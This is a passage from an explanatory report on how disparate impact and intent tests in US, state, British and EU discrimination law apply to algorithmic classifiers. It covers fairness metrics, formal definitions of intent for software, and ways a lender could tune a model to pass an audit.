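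| Housing | Withdrawing its disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act | Proposed January 2026 |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Closed its disparate impact investigations | In force since September 2025 |
| EEOC | Withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines | Proposed; sent to the White House for review |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Changed its disparate impact rule for lending | Final; housing groups sued in May 2026 |
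| Federal Trade Commission | Pared back disparate impact | Reported August 2026 |

How much each step matters depends on who else can sue. Under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private people cannot enforce Title VI's disparate impact rules, so when an agency rescinds its rule, nobody can bring such a claim against the schools or hospitals it funds. Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact because the employment statute itself provides the claim. Leah Cross, a former Amazon driver, complained to the EEOC that delivery quotas which left no time for toilet breaks hurt women more than men. She sued the agency after it closed her case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a judge dismissed the suit in November 2025 but pointed out that Cross could still sue Amazon. A worker in her position loses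 a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal advice, issued two opinions. The one on Title VII concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent", which pushes employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover intentional discrimination. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) lists three limits that the office considers necessary:

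- The employer needs to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.
- The claimant must identify the specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity.
- The claimant must identify an available alternative that would serve that purpose equally well with a smaller disparity.

The last two resemble existing law, though the office would apply them strictly. The first would change the law the most. Background checks and aptitude tests, the latter of which Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*, would be presumptively job-related, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. A classifier fitted to predict performance would pass easily, since a correlation with the target is a rational reason to use almost any feature, including a proxy.

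The Justice Department's opinion on the EEOC's disparate impact policies would still allow liability without a confession where effects support a strong inference of intent, though few disparities produced by a classifier would support one. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* quotes Regan Rush, a former Justice Department official, who overstated the point in objecting that under this approach there is no discrimination unless somebody confesses to it.

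The other opinion concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate impact liability. Home loans would still fall under the Fair Housing Act, but a bank that makes small personal loans, like the one in the loan example, would face no federal claim over its 0.25 selection ratio unless someone could prove intent.

Federal agencies follow these opinions by custom, but the opinions do not bind courts or amend statutes. An employer that relied on the Title VII opinion could still lose to a private claimant under *Griggs* and the 1991 Act.

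### State laws

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, answered the federal government with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance calls disparate impact a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and says that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute. It creates no new obligations, but its signatories can bring cases. The Massachusetts attorney general had already reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over an underwriting model that used the average default rate at each applicant's college. She alleged that using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

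Several states and cities have also written rules specifically for automated decisions:

- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class.
- **California.** Employment regulations in force since October 2025 apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one, and make testing for bias, or a failure to test, relevant evidence.
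- **Connecticut.** Since October 2026, employers cannot use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.
- **New York City.** Since July 2023, employers have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective.

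Illinois's ban on using zip codes as a proxy is easy to obey, but a model can use commuting distance or whether someone has a savings account instead and sort people in much the same way. California's broader definition of a proxy covers those substitutes. Taken literally, it also covers features that correlate with a protected attribute for good reason, such as years of experience, which tracks age. The regulations do not forbid all such features, because employers can still justify using them.

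Not testing is safer under *Feeney*, but in California it can count against an employer. However, under the privilege ruling in *Mobley*, a company that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them.

### Europe and Britain

European and British courts have treated some proxy cases as direct discrimination, which requires no motive there. In the classic British case, Eastleigh's council let people of pensionable age use its swimming pool for free, when women reached that age at 60 and men at 65. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay 75p.

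In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three to two that the council's purpose, to help people on low incomes, was irrelevant. The council had directly discriminated because James would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex. This counterfactual test worked because the council's rule used pensionable age, which divided people between 60 and 64 exactly by sex. In *Feeney*, by contrast, about 39% of the people disadvantaged were men. Few of the proxies that a classifier learns separate groups as exactly as pensionable age did.

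In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Bulgarian electricity company that normally put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one district where most residents were Roma, the company put them six or seven metres up, too high to read, and said this was because people there tampered with meters. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin that most residents shared. It left the decision to the Bulgarian court but listed evidence that could support that finding, including the company's remarks about Roma customers and its failure to produce proof of the tampering.

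So a neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity in a direct discrimination claim even though the match is imperfect. The claim depends on the reason for the treatment, which need not be hostile. It is unclear how this applies to a classifier. In World 1 of the loan example, neighbourhood predicts repayment only because it indicates group, so a claimant could argue that the bank rejects southerners for a reason related to ethnicity. In *CHEZ*, though, people at the company had such a reason themselves. The answer matters because a company can seldom justify direct discrimination, however accurate its model.

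Indirect discrimination is the safer claim. It arises when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Under British law, the rule must be a proportionate means of achieving that aim. The defendant has to prove the justification, which includes a comparison with less harmful alternatives, whereas under Title VII the claimant has to produce the alternative.

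In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom held that claimants in Britain need not explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates on a civil service test was about 40% of the white rate, and nobody knew why. The ruling would help anyone challenging a model whose features interact in ways that its developer cannot trace. In 2020, an Italian court did not even require a statistical comparison when it held that the food delivery company Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated through an algorithm that ranked riders by reliability. The court reasoned from how the algorithm worked, because it treated riders who missed shifts to strike the same as those who missed them for trivial reasons.

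Two other decisions make it risky for a defendant to withhold information or fail to check for bias. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to see an employer's files, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence of discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse the police. That duty binds public bodies, so private employers in Britain have no equivalent obligation to test.

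To test a classifier for discrimination, a company needs to know who belongs to which group, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, who may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, restrict access to it, keep it from third parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not give rejected applicants access to the test results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

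### Which measures the rules use

Almost all of these rules compare selection rates. Title VII and the age statute require a "significant" disparity but set no number. American courts often ask whether the gap exceeds about two standard deviations, using

z = (r_A − r_B) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the groups' selection rates, r is the overall rate, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. This test and the four-fifths rule can disagree in either direction. Among the white and Black candidates who took New Haven's test for lieutenant, r is 31/62, or 0.5, and z is 1.93. The selection ratio of 0.54 fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is just under two standard deviations because so few people took the test. The Supreme Court still treated the city's results as enough to start a disparate impact case. If a national employer accepts 52% of 10,000 white applicants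 and 50% of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is 2.8. Classifiers that score millions of people will often produce gaps like this, which are statistically significant but small.

European law also sets no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, a ratio of 0.89. It doubted that this gap was large enough, but said a smaller one could suffice if it persisted over a long period. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not name a measure.

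New York City specifies a formula for bias audits but no minimum passing ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest group. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers, from whom employers choose. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and the employer interviews only the top 5%, it will interview about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, a ratio of 0.59. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so Mobley's co-claimants would have learned nothing from it about their age claim.

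Rules based on error rates or calibration are rare. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines contain one, though it gets less attention than the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference in scores does not match a difference in job performance. Psychologists were debating similar ideas at the time. The dispute about error rates in COMPAS reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges continue using the scores at sentencing, with a written warning that studies had questioned whether they rated minority offenders as higher risk too often. The court did not say how large a difference in error rates would be unacceptable.

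Banks and colleagues expect this silence to become a problem. When base rates are unequal, removing one disparity often creates another, so courts will usually have to weigh several adverse impacts against each other and against accuracy. They find that existing doctrine gives little guidance on how to do this. They also doubt that the legal categories will remain adequate. A model that sorts people on thousands of features can disadvantage a group that no statute names, defined by some mixture of web browser, apartment number and shopping habits. An auditor with the right data can find the groups that largely coincide with a race, but nobody will have a reason to calculate the selection ratio for a group that only partly resembles one.

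## Whether outcome measures can replace a test of intent

Suppose two banks use the same loan model, which approves everyone in the north of the city and nobody in the south. One bank's manager chose it to keep members of group B from borrowing. The other bank's manager chose it to reduce defaults and did not consider group membership. The two banks' applicant pools are identical in every recorded respect, so both banks approve 80% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B, and repayment rates are the same at both banks.

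Every fairness measure in the earlier sections is calculated from some combination of people's groups, features, scores, decisions and outcomes. These records are the same at both banks, so the selection ratio, error rates and calibration are the same too. Counterfactual fairness adds a causal graph, but the managers are not in the graph. An auditor therefore cannot determine from any amount of such data which manager meant to exclude B.

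A court cannot observe a motive directly, so it infers one from messages, testimony and the order of events, none of which appear in the bank's loan records. Whether an outcome measure may replace that inquiry depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Both banks are at fault if the wrong is leaving creditworthy members of B without loans, but only one is at fault if the wrong is choosing a rule in order to exclude people.

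### Effects as the wrong itself

A rejected applicant is equally worse off whether or not the bank intended to discriminate. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, defends disparate impact law partly because the law lets people challenge a harmful system without proving what its creators intended. It adds that liability for effects gives developers a reason to test their systems.

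A more practical argument is that intent tests don't work on opaque models. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, gives the example of a judge who consults a sentencing tool trained on past sentences. If earlier judges were harsher on Black defendants, and zip code correlates with race, the tool may give zip code great weight. The judge who follows it has no discriminatory purpose, and the tool has no purpose at all. Ranking the features by importance would not show how much zip code mattered in a particular case, because a feature that ranks fourth overall can still decide some cases. Bathaee expects most discrimination claims of this kind to fail before the claimant gains access to evidence, so no expert would examine the tool.

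*Beyond Intent* (2021), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, adds that the motives of the tool's designers are no better guide, because the designers may not be able to control or explain exactly how a complex system reaches its results.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that opacity is not new, because "human cognition is the original black box". Disparate impact law developed to deal with managers whose reasoning nobody could inspect. A model is easier to examine, because an expert can run it again with altered inputs. Kim and Eisler think the law is adequate but claimants lack data. Their point about repeatability applies better to a fixed score than to a language model, whose racial gaps can change with the wording of the prompt. Their argument still weakens the case for a special rule for software, because hidden reasoning would equally justify judging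 managers' decisions by their effects.

Many legislators already focus on effects. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveyed 75 American bills and laws on AI introduced between January 2022 and September 2024. Of the 44 aimed at bias, about 82% regulated what systems produce, usually by requiring tests or audits. The chapter concludes that the law should also correct unequal effects when people make the decisions.

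The main objection to replacing a test of intent with outcome measures is that almost any rule has unequal effects. In *Davis*, the Supreme Court worried that an effects-only rule would threaten many laws that burden the poor more than the rich. A flat licence fee would be an example in a country where some racial groups are poorer than others. Title VII avoids this problem by letting an employer justify a disparity, so showing unequal effects is only the first step in deciding a case.

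Bathaee himself rejects automatic liability for every harmful effect, because it would punish developers for harms they could not predict or guard against. He proposes a sliding scale based on how closely people supervise a model and how well they understand it:

- If people supervise a model they can understand, courts can use ordinary intent tests.
- If they supervise a model they cannot understand, courts should ask whether they were justified in relying on it.
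- If a model they can understand runs with little supervision, they should be liable for failing to take reasonable care.
- If an opaque model runs with little supervision, they should bear the risk even of effects they did not foresee.

Disparities in selection rates are easier to predict than many other harms. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which concerns injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. A bank that knows which group each past applicant belongs to can calculate a model's selection ratio on those applicants before using the model, so it can foresee a disparity without knowing why the model rejects anyone.

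### Effects as evidence of a hidden motive

Kim and Eisler describe a widespread view that disparate impact law helps expose intentional discrimination that would otherwise escape proof. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel adopted a stricter version of this view, which holds that this is the law's only proper use. On this version, liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to decide by race, which the law was supposed to stop.

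How strongly a disparity indicates intent depends on how often disparities arise without intent. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 lenders want to exclude group B, and that all 200 fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 30% of the other 9,800 also fail it, because neighbourhoods are segregated and incomes are unequal. Then 2,940 lenders fail without wanting to exclude group B, so the chance that a failing lender wants to exclude the group is 200/3,140, or about 6%.

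Suppose someone offers every failing lender an equally profitable model with a smaller disparity. If 90% of the hostile lenders and 10% of the others refuse it, that leaves 180 hostile lenders and 294 others, so a lender who refuses has a 38% chance (180/474) of being hostile. These figures are invented, but the difference they illustrate is real, because the manager who wants fewer defaults has little reason to refuse the new model and the one who wants to exclude B has a strong reason.

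On these numbers, even refusal would not show that hostility was more likely than not. If effects matter only as evidence, then most claims against classifiers should fail, including claims by people whom a model rejects only because their neighbourhood indicates their group. A supporter of this view can accept that result and say that subsidies or better credit data should address such harms, rather than a finding of discrimination. This position is coherent, but it leaves the rejected applicants with no claim against the bank.

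Courts have sometimes allowed outcomes, combined with other evidence, to support an inference of intent. *Beyond Intent* describes *Castaneda v. Partida*, in which claimants could make an initial case of discrimination by showing that juries underrepresented their group and that the selection process was open to abuse. The state then had to offer a neutral explanation. In *Rogers v. Lodge*, the Supreme Court inferred a discriminatory purpose behind a county's voting system from facts that included a history of discrimination and the absence of any elected Black official, without identifying whose purpose it was. *Beyond Intent* proposes extending this approach to sentencing tools by requiring the state, which has better access to the tool, to explain it. Since *Callais*, however, voting law has been moving away from such inferences.

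Liability for effects leads to decisions by race only in some cases. An employer can often reduce a disparity by dropping a poor predictor or choosing another model, without treating any applicant differently because of race. But some corrections use race, and some favour people with features that indicate race or sex, as when a hiring model gave higher scores to applicants with long hair in order to select more women.

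Banks and colleagues separate three things that are often confused in this debate: a model's unequal results, its use of proxies, and a person's decision to consider the disparity in order to reduce it. Only the last involves a person thinking about race. A strict rule against considering race could therefore penalize a developer who tries to reduce the disparity, but not a careless one.

*Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* quotes Justice Kagan as saying, during argument over race-conscious college admissions, that someone can offend the Constitution by "devising a proxy mechanism" to achieve the results of a forbidden classification. The manager who uses neighbourhood to exclude B does this. The same principle could also cover a developer who picks features to admit more of B, unless the law distinguishes the purpose of excluding people from that of including them.

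### Software as a risky agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that, because software lacks human intentions, a company could escape liability that requires intent by handing a task to a program. They argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care for using a program instead of a person, and they suggest two methods the law already uses elsewhere. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

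Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of what a person thought. Someone who criticises a public figure is liable for defamation only if they knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that protection, people might stay silent for fear of making an honest mistake. A language model that invents a list of crimes has no freedom to speak that needs protecting. Ayres and Balkin would therefore ask whether its designers took reasonable precautions, as a court would with a defective product.

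They apply their proposal to defamation and copyright. In a discrimination case, the two methods would lead to very different results. If a court presumed that a loan model intended its foreseeable effects, the 0.25 selection ratio would count as intentional discrimination, and the bank would lose the business justification defense it could use against a disparate impact claim. If the court asked about reasonable care instead, the bank could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model and looked for alternatives. This second approach is close to existing disparate impact law but focuses more on the bank's conduct.

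The argument from freedom does not fully answer *Davis*. The Supreme Court also worried that a test based on unequal effects alone would invalidate many ordinary laws, and that concern remains when an official uses software. It is a serious objection to presuming intent from foreseeable effects, but a less serious one to a standard of reasonable care, because a careful agency could keep a useful rule that had unequal effects.

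A court applying that standard would still have to decide how large a disparity is acceptable and how to measure it. It would also need to keep an intent test for people, because the manager who wants to exclude B might test the model thoroughly, document everything and keep the model after the tests confirmed that it excluded B. Ayres and Balkin's approach allows for this, since they would apply mostly ordinary defamation rules to a person who uses a language model to produce a false accusation.

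### Defining intention for software

Some computer scientists think intention can be defined precisely enough to apply to software. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test based on whether an agent would still act the same way if an outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to receive the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

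More formally, let V(a) be the value an agent expects from an action a. The agent intends an outcome o if another action a′ would be at least as good once o was guaranteed:

V(a′, with o guaranteed) ≥ V(a)

This separates the two managers. In World 2 of the loan example, the alternative to using the model might be to approve all 1,000 applicants:

| Choice | Defaults | Loans to members of B |
|---|---|---|
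| Use the model | 70 | 100 |
| Approve everyone | 200 | 500 |
| Approve everyone, if B's southerners would get no loan anyway | 96 | 100 |
| Approve everyone, if defaults would stay at 70 anyway | 70 | 500 |

The manager who wants to exclude B would be just as happy to approve everyone if B's southerners would get no loan anyway. The manager who wants fewer defaults would still prefer the model, because approving everyone would raise defaults from 70 to 96. That manager would give up the model only if defaults stayed at 70 without it.

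People can have more than one reason for an action. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, and would not give for any one of these reasons alone. Under their full definition, the intended outcomes are the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. A manager who adopted the model only because it would both cut defaults and exclude B would therefore have intended both. This fits *Feeney*, which requires that the decision-maker acted at least in part because of the harm.

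The definition is harder to apply to the classifier itself. The trained loan model gives each applicant the same score whatever anyone guarantees, so it has no choice that a guarantee could change. The definition is easier to apply to the training procedure, which selects weights that reduce errors. Guaranteeing that B would be rejected would not affect that selection, because the sum that training minimises includes only scores and repayments. On this analysis, training does not aim to exclude B in either World 1 or World 2.

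But training might separate the groups as a means of reducing errors. Suppose we replace the model's scores with random ones that still give the high score to 80% of A and 20% of B. In World 1, 86% of the people with high scores would still repay, so the new scores would be just as accurate. In World 2, the figure would fall from 86% to 82%, because the random scores would lose the information about neighbourhood. So in World 1 the scores are useful only because they separate the groups, and an analyst might call that separation an intended means.

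Another example from Ward and colleagues shows why this is doubtful. Louis is driving on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He does not intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. Similarly, the bank's training data contain no variable for group, and the procedure separates A from B without representing either.

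*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists ten conditions for judging an agent's intent, including that the agent can choose actions, make plans, use its own causal model to predict the results of its actions, and prefer some results to others. A loan model that only estimates who will repay has no model of what happens to people after it rejects them. It falls well short of these conditions, although a more capable AI agent might not.

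Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim can be implicit, in which case it is enough that the agent could have taken another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by pointing out that courts infer aims from conduct, such as firing a loaded gun at another person's head.

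In discrimination cases, counting an implicit aim of this kind as intent would turn many known side effects into intended ones. A bank that kept its model after learning of another with a smaller disparity would have intended the disparity, whatever its reason for keeping the model. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts had not intended to disadvantage women, but under this standard it would have, since its legislators could have foreseen that adding a few points to veterans' scores would do less harm.

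Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, also formalises a weaker kind of intent. Suppose an owner bombs their own plane for the insurance money. They may not want the passengers to die, but they know that if the bomb explodes, the passengers almost certainly will. The owner obliquely intends the deaths if either of these probabilities exceeds a high threshold C:

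P(deaths | bomb planted) > C

P(deaths | bomb planted and the owner's aim achieved) > C

The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. The bomb may have only a 1.5% chance of exploding, but the deaths are almost certain if the owner gets what they want. English law can treat this as enough intent for murder.

Under this definition, both managers intend the disparity once they have seen the figures, because they know that using the model will reject most of B. Under *Feeney*, this knowledge is not a discriminatory purpose, so on this point the constitutional test is stricter than the English law of murder. Calling the harm "intended" therefore settles a dispute about a classifier only if the parties agree on which kind of intent the law requires.

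AI agents that pursue goals over many steps may fit these definitions better. Drawing on experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies, Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the agent a legal person. If an employer asked an agent to fill a job and let it choose where to advertise, a researcher could run the agent repeatedly, sometimes telling it that members of B will not apply wherever it advertises. If the agent avoided B's neighbourhoods except when told this, that would be some evidence that it avoided them to exclude B. Experiments that edit a model's activations are weaker evidence of an aim, because they show what information affects a decision but not the decision's purpose.

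### What the developer knew

Many people contribute to a classifier's decisions, and *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* asks whose intent should count. A duty to test the classifier, or to have a person review its results, reduces this problem because someone then knows, or should know, about a disparity.

The chapter uses Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as an example. If Amazon had used the tool without knowing that it penalised women, it might have argued that the tool served a business need and had no good alternative. Had it known, that argument would have been harder to make, because fixing the tool would have been an obvious alternative. Such knowledge therefore helps a claimant under Title VII, but it does not satisfy the constitutional test, even if a reviewer repeatedly sees the tool choose men.

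Records can also help establish purpose if they include reasons as well as results. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy often keeps outsiders from examining software, and therefore recommends codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who heard a manager explain why the bank chose neighbourhood as a feature has evidence that could distinguish the two managers. An impact statement could record the stated reason before anyone sues.

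A manager who expects a court to read the impact statement can write down an innocent reason, but it is harder to keep messages, test requests and later choices consistent with that reason. Companies may respond by not testing at all, or by keeping the tests confidential through their lawyers, so a duty to test needs some penalty for failing to test.

Bathaee describes wilful blindness, in which someone believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids learning it. Courts can treat that person as if they knew, so a manager who suspected a disparity and told staff not to calculate selection rates could not rely on ignorance. This would establish that the manager knew of the disparity, but not that causing it was their purpose.

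Sometimes the parties can fix a disparity without settling what anyone intended. In 2022 the US government alleged that Meta had intentionally discriminated in delivering housing advertisements. Its system disproportionately showed advertisements for homes in mostly Black zip codes to Black users, and advertisements for homes in mostly white zip codes to white users. Meta quickly agreed to add a second system that would make each advertisement's audience more representative of the people eligible to see it.

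### When intent and disparity come apart

An intent test and an outcome measure can agree or disagree in four situations:

| | Selection rates differ | Selection rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant to exclude a group | Both can detect a problem, but only the intent test identifies the motive | Only the intent test can detect it |
| Nobody meant to exclude a group | Only the outcome measure can detect it | Neither detects a problem |

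The manager who wants to cut defaults belongs in the lower left of the table. People who think effects matter in themselves and people who treat them only as evidence of intent disagree mainly about whether the law should act in such cases.

Selection rates can be equal because an attempt to exclude B failed. Suppose a manager adds census tract to a model to exclude B, but the model would have rejected exactly the same people without it. Under Ashton's definitions, the manager still intended to exclude B, because intent does not depend on success. But no applicant lost a loan because of the change, so a law concerned with harm would have little to correct.

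Deliberate harm can also succeed without changing the group averages. Suppose a manager wants to keep Black women out of a job, and hides this by rejecting white men at the same rate:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

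If an employer hires half of its Black applicants, half of its white applicants, half of the men and half of the women, an auditor who checks race and sex separately will calculate a selection ratio of 1 for each. The employer may still have hired only 20% of the Black women, compared with 80% of the Black men and 80% of the white women. Michael Kearns and other computer scientists called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018 and proposed checking a large collection of subgroups.

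The lower right of the table has the same weakness. If these hiring rates arose from training without anyone planning them, the harm to Black women would be just as large, and an auditor who checked race and sex only separately would still miss it. Subgroup measures are therefore useful whether or not anyone had a bad motive.

Checking more subgroups also produces more false alarms. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, subgroups besides the whole population, because a subgroup can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore each characteristic. If the model treats every subgroup alike and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor should expect about 2,950 false alarms. Statistical corrections can reduce that number, but they make real disparities harder to detect, especially in small subgroups. A message in which the manager names Black women as the target would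 show the auditor which comparison to make. Evidence of intent and outcome measures can therefore make each other more useful.

### Tuning a model to pass

A company that knows how a regulator will judge its model can adjust the model to pass. The easiest rule to get around is a ban on certain inputs. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* warns that a company can point to the absence of race from its model's inputs as proof that its decisions were not based on race, even if the model uses a proxy for it. The manager who wants to exclude B doesn't have to change the loan model to comply, because group was never an input.

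A rule about outcomes takes more effort to evade. Suppose the regulator applies the four-fifths rule to loan approvals. The bank approves 400 of the 500 applicants in A and 100 of the 500 in B, so it needs 220 more approvals in B to reach the required 320. The manager could approve another 220, but with a credit limit of $100 instead of the usual $10,000. The selection ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.80, which passes. Average credit per applicant would be $8,000 in A and $2,044 in B, a ratio of 0.26.

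The regulator could respond by measuring the amount of credit, and the bank could then change interest rates or make members of B wait longer. Any finite list of measures will leave some differences unchecked, but each new measure limits what the manager can do. If the regulator required the same credit limits, interest rates and waiting times for everyone, the bank would have to make 320 ordinary loans to members of B to pass. The manager might still want to exclude them but would largely have failed.

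Even then, the bank could choose the wrong 320 people. It might approve those most likely to default and refuse more reliable borrowers, then cite the losses as an argument against lending to B. Equal opportunity would address this by comparing approval rates among people who would repay. But the bank does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the regulator would need other data, such as a random sample of extra approvals.

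Adjusting a model to pass the test is not by itself evidence of bad intent. The manager who wants to cut defaults might make the same changes to the approval rates to obey the law or to treat B more fairly. A regulator can learn more by checking outcomes that the bank did not know would be measured. If the bank has improved its treatment of B, the improvement should usually appear in credit limits, prices or repayment among new borrowers as well as in the announced measure. If only the announced measure improves, the bank has probably fitted its model to the test, though it may have done so out of carelessness rather than to exclude anyone.
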